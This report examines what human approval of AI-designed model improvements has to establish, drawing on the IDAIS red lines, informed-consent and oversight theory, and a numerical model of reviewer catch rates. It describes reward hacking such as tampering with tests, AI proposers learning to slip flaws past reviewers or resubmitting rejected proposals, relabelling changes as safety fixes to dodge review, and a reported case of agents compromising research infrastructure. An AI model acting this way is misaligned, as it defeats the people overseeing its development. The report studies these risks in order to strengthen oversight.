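# What Human Approval of an AI-Designed Model Improvement Must Establish

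## The approval rule and how models are now built

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to write the code, run the experiments and design the training methods behind the next generation of AI systems. The extreme form of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor with little or no human help. Several proposals for limiting the danger require a person to consent before an AI system improves itself or builds a better one. This report calls that person or group the approver. How much protection the rule gives depends on what the approver has found out before consenting.

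### The Beijing statement

One influential version of the rule comes from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 people signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five "red lines" for AI development, which concern self-replication and self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators.

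The red line on self-improvement rules out any AI system that can replicate or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A second sentence extends this from exact copies to the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". AI systems at the leading companies mostly help design successor models, new models meant to replace or surpass them, rather than rewrite themselves. Without the second sentence, a developer could argue that this work falls outside the rule.

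The rule concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a system that can improve itself but doesn't would still violate it. The rule also requires human assistance as well as approval, which suggests that the signatories pictured people taking part in the work, not only signing it off.

The signatories did not define improvement, which could mean anything from a new generation of model to a faster piece of training code. They also did not specify whether approval applies to a plan or to a finished model, what form it takes, or what the approver must know. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, but this is their interpretation of the rule, which does not say so explicitly.

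A passage on measurement is the closest the statement comes to a standard of evidence. In it, the signatories put the burden on developers to show convincingly that they will not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In the same passage, IDAIS called for investment in automating model evaluation "with appropriate human oversight". So the signatories already expected AI developers to automate part of the checking, but did not say what oversight would be appropriate.

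### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Making one involves roughly five stages.

Pretraining comes first. The developer chooses an architecture (the mathematical structure that holds the weights), collects a very large amount of text and other data, and decides how much computing power to use. The weights start out as random numbers. For weeks or months, a training program feeds the network passages from the data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, so that staff can test the model midway or return to an earlier state if something breaks.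 People make the biggest decisions before the run begins, because mistakes are expensive to fix afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues point out that removing a flaw from a trained model means retraining it, and that the flaw may go unnoticed.

A pretrained network can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training adds these habits. Staff usually begin by training the network on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a person, a piece of software or another model. Much of post-training therefore depends on labelling, which means attaching judgments to data, such as "this answer is better than that one" or "this proof contains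 an error". Current models also write out their working before they answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought.

Developers do much of their alignment work during post-training. Alignment is how well a model's aims and behavior match what its developers intend, including when nobody is observing it. Post-training also leads to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure in a way the measure's designers did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests.

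Next, staff evaluate the model. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model the code and a bug report from a real software project, and scores it on whether its fix passes the project's tests. Other evaluations look for dangerous abilities or signs of misalignment. People then read the results and decide whether to train the model further, put it into use or stop work on it.

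Internal use usually comes before release, and this gap matters for the approval rule. Employees run the new model as an agent by placing it inside a scaffold, software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and the ability to work in a loop. They then use it for tasks that include work on the next model. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both in use inside their companies before public deployment, and that rules that apply only at public deployment do not cover the risks of this period. At release, the last stage, the developer decides who gets access and with what safeguards.

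The real process is less orderly than five stages suggest. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, considers sorting AI research by training stage but decides against it, because tasks such as writing experiment code recur in every stage and actual training is far more complicated than pretraining followed by post-training. Improvements also tend to arrive piecemeal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers designing an improvement, writing evaluations for it, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, watching for bugs and misaligned behaviour, and finally integrating successful ideas into a core training run. That sequence has at least two natural points for a human decision. Someone can approve the training plan, which is the full description of a run before it starts, or the trained model, which is the weights the run produces.

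People can also step in partway. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, and the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by another 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop, and total activity in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed barely changed.

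### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026. The numbers measure different things, and some of them are easy to over-read.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that as of May the company's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged, or accepted, into the shared production codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

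METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, used standard economic models to estimate how much more research eight times the code represents. In the simplest model, output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the job. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, an eightfold rise in code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output per researcher. All of METR's models gave a figure above two, but they assume that a line of code today is as good and as compact as a line written before 2025, and Anthropic's caveat puts that assumption in doubt.

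Output per researcher is also not the same as the pace of research, since experiments still have to wait for computing power and for people to judge them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's risk report that August described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. METR examined the company from the inside between August and October. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate, with 1.3 or three times also plausible, and that AI accounted for roughly four fifths of the speedup. A rough doubling seems a better guide to the pace of research than the eightfold figure.

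Who makes the decisions matters more to the approval rule than speed does. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing code, running infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, picking the next idea). It reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. In one test, Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when a human researcher had taken an unproductive turn, and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the human choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

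A later Anthropic publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, measures more directly how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, where it works autonomously with little or no human involvement. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at "collaborates" or higher. Epoch AI describes such ratings as quite subjective, so the exact percentage matters less than the definition. Human approval is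 part of the definition of level 4 and much of what separates it from level 5. On this scale, about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development already depends on people approving work that AI mostly did by itself.

OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. In an interview that Bodkin and colleagues cite, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AI writes 80 per cent of the company's code. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the ratio measures how long agents ran, not how much they accomplished. The company also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction,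 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

AI now does some engineering with almost no human involvement. Willison (2026) transcribed a November presentation to investors in which the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described getting Claude to run on a new make of chip. Brown said such work had once taken dozens of engineers months, but Mythos did it in three days "with basically no human intervention". His colleagues could at least see whether the result ran, whereas a change to how a model learns is harder to check.

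### What an approver would have to establish

In a hypothetical case, an AI system at a frontier developer is working on post-training. Graders currently label each worked answer to a mathematics problem as right or wrong. The system proposes that a model instead label every step of the answer as sound or unsound, so that training can reward good reasoning that ends in a slip and stop rewarding lucky guesses. It reports that when it tried the new labels on a small model, the score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 61 to 66 per cent. Its written justification is that step labels show the training program where the reasoning goes wrong, so the model learns to catch its mistakes earlier. It asks to use the method on the company's next flagship model. The change, the evidence and the justification together make up the proposal.

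The case is hypothetical but plausible. Anthropic has already used automated researchers for alignment post-training. It warned that their work may have damaged abilities it did not measure, and that its tests were only proxies for misalignment in real use.

An approver who receives the labelling proposal might have to establish the gain, the alignment of the new model and the reasons for the design. The approver would want to know whether the five-point gain means the model is better at mathematics, and whether the new labels caused it. Chance, extra computing power or reward hacking could each produce the same score.

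A real gain would not show that the successor model is aligned. Training that rewards steps for looking sound to a grader could teach a model to write persuasive steps whether or not they are sound, in mathematics and elsewhere, and a mathematics benchmark would not detect this.

The system's justification can be plausible, and even correct about the method, without being faithful. A faithful justification gives the actual reasons for the choice. For example, the system may have tried forty labelling schemes, kept the one with the highest score and written the explanation afterwards.

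## What separates approval from a formality

An approver could sign the labelling proposal without checking the gain, the new model's alignment or the reasons for the design, and the developer's records would look the same as if the approver had checked all three. Distinguishing approval from a mere signature requires a definition of approval and an explanation of what makes it worth having.

### Approval, notification and veto

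Approval is a decision by a person or group to allow a change that cannot go ahead without that decision. If the approver is ill, has doubts or forgets to answer, the training run does not start.

Several weaker arrangements resemble approval. With notification, the developer or the AI system tells someone about a change before making it but does not need an answer. Under a no-objection rule, the change goes ahead unless someone objects by a set date, so silence counts as consent even if the person never opened the proposal. A person who has only a veto can stop a change, but nobody has to ask them first, and a year without vetoes may only mean that they were not looking.

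Supervision means watching work already under way and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight in roughly this way and gives the example of a radiologist who overrides an AI system's faulty reading of a scan. Unlike someone who only approved the plan, a supervisor can catch a fault that appears halfway through a training run, but the run starts without the supervisor's consent.

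Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank AI agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts this scale for agents that organisations build in-house, describes the approver as someone the agent contacts only when it needs a go-ahead in specified risky situations. Approval is one step from the end of the scale, where an observer can only monitor, and it depends on someone specifying the risky situations correctly. Feng and colleagues also count AI agents as possible users, so their scale allows an AI system to be the approver, while the Beijing statement requires a human.

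### Approval as informed authorisation

A patient's signature on a consent form can also mean a great deal or very little. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two senses of informed consent. The first is consent that satisfies an institution's rules. They cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. The second is autonomous authorisation, in which the patient substantially understands the plan, is substantially free from control by others, and intentionally authorises the professional to proceed.

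Someone who authorises a treatment uses their own authority to give another person the right to act, and takes on some responsibility for what follows. A patient who only submits to a doctor's order has agreed to it without authorising it.

Either kind of consent can occur without the other. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, a well-informed nineteen-year-old agrees after long thought to give her twin sister a kidney. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is legally invalid in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one.

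Much of this carries over to AI development. Whoever approves the labelling proposal would have to understand how step labels affect training and intend to permit this run, rather than click through a batch of requests. A manager who has already promised a launch date could not make the decision for them. On this account, it would not matter that an AI system designed the change, because authorisation does not depend on where a proposal came from. The permission would cover only what was approved, so an approver who permits step labels for mathematics in one run has not permitted them for everything the model learns.

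The analogy is weakest on the purpose of consent, since medical consent protects the person who gives it. Patients may turn down a good treatment or accept a poor one because the body is theirs, and Faden and Beauchamp justify medical consent by respect for that freedom. The approver of a frontier model decides for people who will bear the risk and were never asked, and has no comparable right to choose badly. An approver could understand the proposal, feel no pressure, fully intend to permit it and still be a poor judge of whether it is dangerous.

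Philosophers also dispute whether understanding is necessary. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs and Ignorance* denies that ignorance or false belief compromises a person's ability to direct herself. If that is right, an ignorant approval could still be autonomous. But being autonomous would not make it more useful to anyone relying on it, which suggests that approvers should have to understand what they approve to protect other people's safety, not their own autonomy.

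### Approval as effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person needs to meet to do that.

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is a refusal if another team can start the same training run the next day.
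- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the system, the risk and the available remedies. They do not need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone too exhausted or bored to pay attention fails this condition.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must also check an AI system's recommendations for fairness, when the only remedy is to interview candidates who look weaker. An approver whose bonus depends on the release date has a similar conflict.

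The first three conditions, they argue, are also what makes a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. All four come in degrees, and working conditions affect them. People who see a system's answer before forming their own view tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Accountability can also backfire, for example when refusing a proposal requires a written report and approving it takes one click, so an approver with vague but well-founded doubts may approve it.

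Sterz and colleagues count a person's knowledge as sufficient when it allows them to achieve their objectives. Judging whether an approver knew enough therefore requires already knowing whether the approver can stop bad proposals. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, because overseeing a factory robot requires a different amount of knowledge from overseeing a university admissions tool. That is reasonable for a general definition, but it gives the approver of a training change no threshold to meet.

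Other researchers judge oversight by its results. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces risk, and Gaube and colleagues assess it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the four conditions are a good guide to why oversight fails, but meeting them does not prove that it works. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether people can supervise AI systems well is mixed. They also note the irony that organisations often adopt an AI system because it is supposed to outperform human experts, then ask those experts to catch its mistakes.

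### Approval as acceptance of responsibility

A third account comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that someone who reflexively presses a button when a light comes on is involved in the decision but does not control it. They propose two necessary conditions for control.

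The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that the behaviour would change if either were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case is in a position to prevent a bad outcome, even though everyone means well.

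On this view, an approval is meaningful when the approver understands the change and accepts responsibility for its consequences. People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to examine it more carefully. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than overseers who had one. This suggests that an approver without a meaningful choice may not feel responsible, even if the paperwork says they are. The finding is about how people felt, so it does not show that a real choice makes overseers better at preventing crashes.

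A person who had little control over a system can also be held responsible for its failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, and they got it wrong because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged that night, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

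An approver who sees only a dashboard that others designed, and who signs for whatever it leaves out, is in much the same position as a commander ordered to take responsibility for a weapon they cannot assess. A company might even value the signature mainly because it supplies someone to blame. The commander does not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires understanding as well as accepting responsibility. Without understanding, accepting responsibility settles who gets the blame but does not improve the decision.

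### What an approval is evidence of

These accounts all describe the approver, but a board member, regulator or member of the public who relies on an approval needs to know how much more confident it should make them in the proposal. An approval should raise their confidence only if the approver would probably have withheld it from a bad proposal.

The tracking condition contains the same idea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take it from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. They illustrate it with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A reviewer who is swayed by clear writing and tidy charts can make the same mistake. They will judge well as long as the good proposals happen to be the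 well-presented ones, but an AI system can present a bad proposal just as neatly.

An approver must be more likely to accept a good proposal than a bad one. Someone who refuses 60 per cent of all proposals at random will stop most of the bad ones, but their approval is no evidence that a proposal is good.

Some invented numbers show how much a fairly good reviewer adds. Suppose that an AI system submits 1,000 proposals and that 50 of them, or 5 per cent, are bad, meaning that a fully informed approver would refuse them. The reviewer catches 60 per cent of the bad proposals and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. That lets through 20 bad proposals and 855 good ones, so 20 out of 875 approved proposals are bad, or about 2.3 per cent. In general, if *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the share of bad ones caught and *r* the share of good ones rejected, the share of approved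 proposals that are bad is

*b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)].

The table compares this reviewer with several others. Its last column gives the chance that at least one of 20 approved proposals is bad, assuming each is bad independently of the rest.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Share of approvals that are bad | Chance of a bad one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
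| Approves everything | 50 | 950 | 5.0% | 64% |
| Refuses 60% of everything at random | 20 | 380 | 5.0% | 64% |
| Catches 60% of bad, rejects 10% of good | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 37% |
| Catches 30% of bad, rejects 10% of good | 35 | 855 | 3.9% | 55% |
| Catches none of the bad, rejects 10% of good | 50 | 855 | 5.5% | 68% |

The reviewer who catches 60 per cent of bad proposals cuts the risk in any one approval by more than half. Over 20 approvals, the chance that at least one bad proposal has got through is still more than one in three. If a single bad approval could do serious or irreversible harm, that is a poor safeguard on its own. This reviewer also turns down 95 good proposals along with 30 bad ones. About three out of four refusals are therefore mistakes, and colleagues who notice this will press the reviewer to refuse fewer proposals.

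It is generous to assume that bad approvals are independent. If a reviewer has a blind spot and an AI system keeps proposing variants of one idea, bad approvals will cluster. The average stays at just under half a bad approval per 20, but many batches of 20 will have none and a few will have several. One bad approval can also lead to others, because a flawed successor model that helps design the next one may raise the share of later proposals that are bad.

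A developer could estimate its own catch rate by planting proposals it knows to be bad. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related suggestion by Chan and colleagues, "oversight red-teaming", in which an organisation directs an AI system to subvert research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its oversight detects it. Bodkin and colleagues object that this emphasises automated oversight over the understanding of the people involved. A small trial would also give only a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted proposals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from about 36 to 81 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, 3.6 per cent of approvals would be bad at the low end of that interval and 1.1 per cent at the high end.

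### Proposers that learn what reviewers miss

The 60 per cent depends on which kinds of bad proposal arrive as well as on the reviewer, but the calculation holds it fixed. A reviewer might catch nearly every proposal that lacks a proper comparison experiment but almost none in which the benchmark questions have leaked into the training data, so the 60 per cent would change with the mix of the two.

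Suppose the developer trains the proposing system on past approvals and refusals, or lets it read past refusals before it writes the next proposal. Fewer proposals will lack comparison experiments, but leaked questions will remain as common because nothing discourages them. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. If approval is the reward, training reinforces whatever gets past the reviewer, which is a form of reward hacking.

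As the mix shifts, the catch rate falls. Once it reaches 10 per cent, the reviewer rejects the same share of good and bad proposals, and approval carries no information. Below that point, an approved proposal is more likely to be bad than one that nobody reviewed. The decline would be hard to see in the records, because as the catch rate fell from 60 to 10 per cent, the share of all proposals rejected would drop only from 12.5 to 10 per cent. Managers could easily take that drop as a sign that the proposals were getting better.

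Resubmission has a similar effect even if the system learns nothing from refusals. If reviews are independent and a bad proposal has a 40 per cent chance of approval in each, it has a 78 per cent chance of getting through within three attempts. A developer can reduce this risk by counting attempts, changing reviewers and planting new kinds of flaw. It can also hide the reasons for refusals from the proposing system, but then the system cannot use them to improve its proposals.

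### Hard cases

By this reasoning, a meaningful approval is a required decision by someone who can refuse and who would probably have refused a bad proposal and accepted a good one. This definition is hard to apply in some cases.

Suppose an approver signs the labelling proposal without reading it, and the new method turns out to be safe and effective. The approver made the right decision, and is responsible for it in the way someone who decides by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. But the approval was a formality, because they would have signed a dangerous proposal just as readily. A careful reviewer who catches most bad proposals will sometimes approve one, and that approval is meaningful even though it is mistaken.

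An approver can also be right by luck in a less obvious way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a standard example in which someone watches Federer win match point and concludes that he is this year's Wimbledon champion. He is, but because of rain the broadcaster was showing last year's final. An approver could likewise study a thorough set of test results that, through a filing error, came from an earlier checkpoint. If the current model would also have passed, the approver's belief about it is justified and true. But they would have approved the model even if it had failed, so their approval is not evidence about that model.

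Approvals made under a deadline are harder to judge. An approver may understand the proposal well but have to decide by Friday, when the computers reserved for the run become available. Refusing would leave expensive machines idle, but it is still a real option. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a production line. The approval can therefore be meaningful, provided that the run waits if the approver hasn't answered by Friday. If the run would start anyway, the arrangement is a no-objection rule. Even if the run waits, haste can lead the approver to miss more bad proposals. If it cut the catch rate from 60 to 30 per cent, the share of approvals that are bad would rise from 2.3 to 3.9 per cent.

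The last case is a committee in which no member understands the whole proposal. One member knows the data, another knows reinforcement learning and a third knows the safety tests. A strict reading of the tracing condition rules this out, because the condition requires one person who both understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. Bodkin and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect one person to answer for every part of a modern AI project. Their comprehension audits would require only that each key aspect has a responsible person who understands it.

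The more lenient standard seems right for faults within one member's field, but some faults arise only when parts from different fields are combined. In the labelling proposal, the step labels may be accurate enough and the training procedure sound, yet together they could reward steps for looking convincing. If each member checks only their own part, all three can approve in good conscience without anyone having examined the combination. If half of the bad proposals had faults of this kind, a committee that caught none of them and 60 per cent of the rest would catch only 30 per cent overall.

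Three people who each reviewed the whole proposal would do far better. If each had the original 60 and 10 per cent rates, made errors independently and could block the proposal alone, they would catch about 94 per cent of the bad proposals, and fewer than 0.5 per cent of approvals would be bad. They would also reject 27 per cent of the good ones. Few committees have three such people, and colleagues with similar training tend to miss the same problems. A more practical remedy is to make one member responsible for how the parts interact, with enough time and knowledge to investigate it and the authority to refuse. The assignment has to be explicit. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

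## Which changes count as improvements needing approval

The Beijing statement does not define improvement, so a developer that adopts its rule has to decide which of the changes its AI systems propose every day need approval. Too narrow a definition will let dangerous changes go ahead without review, but if the definition is too broad, the approver will spend most of the day on trivial requests and will probably catch fewer of the dangerous changes.

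Whether a change needs approval could depend on what it alters, what resources it uses, how much it raises measured capability, or how much it speeds up further AI research. Each criterion misclassifies some changes.

### Four definitions of improvement

A rule requiring approval for any change to a model's weights or training data would miss some improvements, because an AI system can improve a great deal while its weights stay the same. It would still be the simplest rule, since staff would know before they started whether it applied, and nobody would have to measure anything.

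*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they test each change on a benchmark instead. Their system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studies logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

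After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The changes behind these gains were fairly mundane, such as replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one. The weights of the underlying model never changed, so a rule covering only weights and data would not have required approval for any of these changes. A developer could extend the rule to scaffolds, tools and prompts, but then correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would need approval too.

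A definition based on resources would require approval for any change that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Such a rule is easy to check because developers already plan and record their computing use, but it works badly for changes that save resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models write programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for further attempts. AlphaEvolve found a way to run a core calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training of its own underlying model by 1 per cent. The rule could also cover work that improves nothing, such as repeating an old training run because the weights were lost, which uses a huge amount of computing power.

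Faster code can also loosen a resource limit without anyone changing it. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gains would probably be much smaller on a developer's main training code, which experts have already spent years optimising. But if that code became even twice as fast, a limit expressed in hours of chip use would allow twice as much training. A limit on arithmetic operations would avoid this problem, but a better algorithm that needs fewer operations would still allow more training within the limit.

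Measured capability is closer to what most people mean by improvement. By this definition, a change needs approval if it raises the system's score on agreed tests by more than a set amount. AlphaEvolve's faster calculation would not qualify, because it makes the model faster to train but no more capable. One problem is that the score exists only after someone has made the change, so a developer might train a whole model before learning that it needed permission. A trial on a small model, like the one in the labelling proposal, can give only a forecast of the full model's score.

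Defining an improvement by its effect on the pace of AI research best fits the fear behind the rule, which is that AI will improve AI faster than people can keep up. This definition would leave out changes that are dangerous for other reasons, such as a new dataset that makes a model much better at designing pathogens but no better at AI research. It is also the hardest to apply. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found conflicting evidence on whether automation has sped up AI progress at all. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If it is unclear whether all AI assistance combined has changed the pace, the effect of a single change will usually be impossible to measure.

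### Seven hard cases

The table applies a narrow version of each definition to seven kinds of change.

| Change | Alters weights or training data? | Needs a large training run? | Raises the score? | Speeds up AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rewritten prompt | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| More computation at run time | No | No | Usually | If the model does research |
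| Smaller distilled model | Yes | Usually not | Not compared with the larger model | If it makes research cheaper |
| Safety fix that also raises capability | Usually | Usually not | Yes | Sometimes |
| Agent that edits its own scaffold | No | No | If the edits work | If the agent does research |
| Better scheduling of data centres | No | No | No | Yes, by freeing computing power |

Only the last column never gives a flat "no", and it is also the column that a developer would find hardest to fill in.

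A distilled model is a small model trained to imitate a larger one. It normally scores lower than the original, so under a capability test it would count as a step backwards. But if it costs a tenth as much to run, the developer can run ten times as many copies on research for the same money. Data-centre scheduling is even further from what people usually call AI self-improvement. A scheduling rule discovered by AlphaEvolve continuously recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, some of which could go to training AI.

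Safety fixes should need approval too, even though a developer might want to exempt them, because they can also improve capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The starting point was the weak model's performance, and the target was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Success meant closing as much of that gap as possible while training the strong model with only the weak model's supervision. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. This was safety research, but a method that succeeded at it would also make models more capable. Exempting safety work would let some sizeable capability gains through without approval, and it would give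 an AI system that wanted to avoid review a reason to describe its proposals as safety fixes.

### Gains from outside the base model

Several of these cases are non-model gains, a term Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use in *Position* for improvements that do not come from pretraining or standard post-training. Inference gain comes from using more computation at run time. Systems gain comes from additions such as tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from combining a model with restricted resources such as classified data. A non-model gain can still involve a change to the model itself, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

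These gains can be large. Goemans and colleagues report that one method of using extra run-time computation made a small open model, with about four billion weights, perform as well as much larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. They conclude that pre-release tests are becoming a less reliable guide to what people will be able to do with a model.

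A test score therefore describes a model together with a particular scaffold and run-time budget. Suppose an approver accepts a new model because it failed at a dangerous task when given an hour. If a research team later gives the same model a week and better tools, the earlier failure is only weak evidence about what the system in use can do.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Many of the most impressive systems, including Google's vulnerability-finding agent Big Sleep, run on models at or near the frontier. They reply that non-model gains increase the number of people who can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level still depends on the model. This is a good reply about misuse by the public, but it is weaker inside a single developer, where the people running the experiments already have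 the best model.

The results from the Darwin Gödel Machine support a position between the two. Zhang and colleagues ran the starting scaffold and the best evolved scaffold with models that had played no part in the search. The evolved scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 23 to 33 per cent with o3-mini and from 19 to 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain about four times as large. Approval of a scaffold should therefore lapse, or the scaffold should at least be tested again, when the developer puts a different model inside it.

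### Changes to the improvement process

The effect of a change can matter more than its form. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, describes a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. The agent could add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting, which would change how it does its job. Or it could rewrite a different prompt, the one that selects training examples, so that later versions learn from more cases in which someone caught a missed test. This would change how those versions learn. It could also replace the procedure for revising the selection rules, for instance by searching over several candidate rules instead of adjusting one rule according to how often the agent fails. That would change how the system improves its own learning from then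 on.

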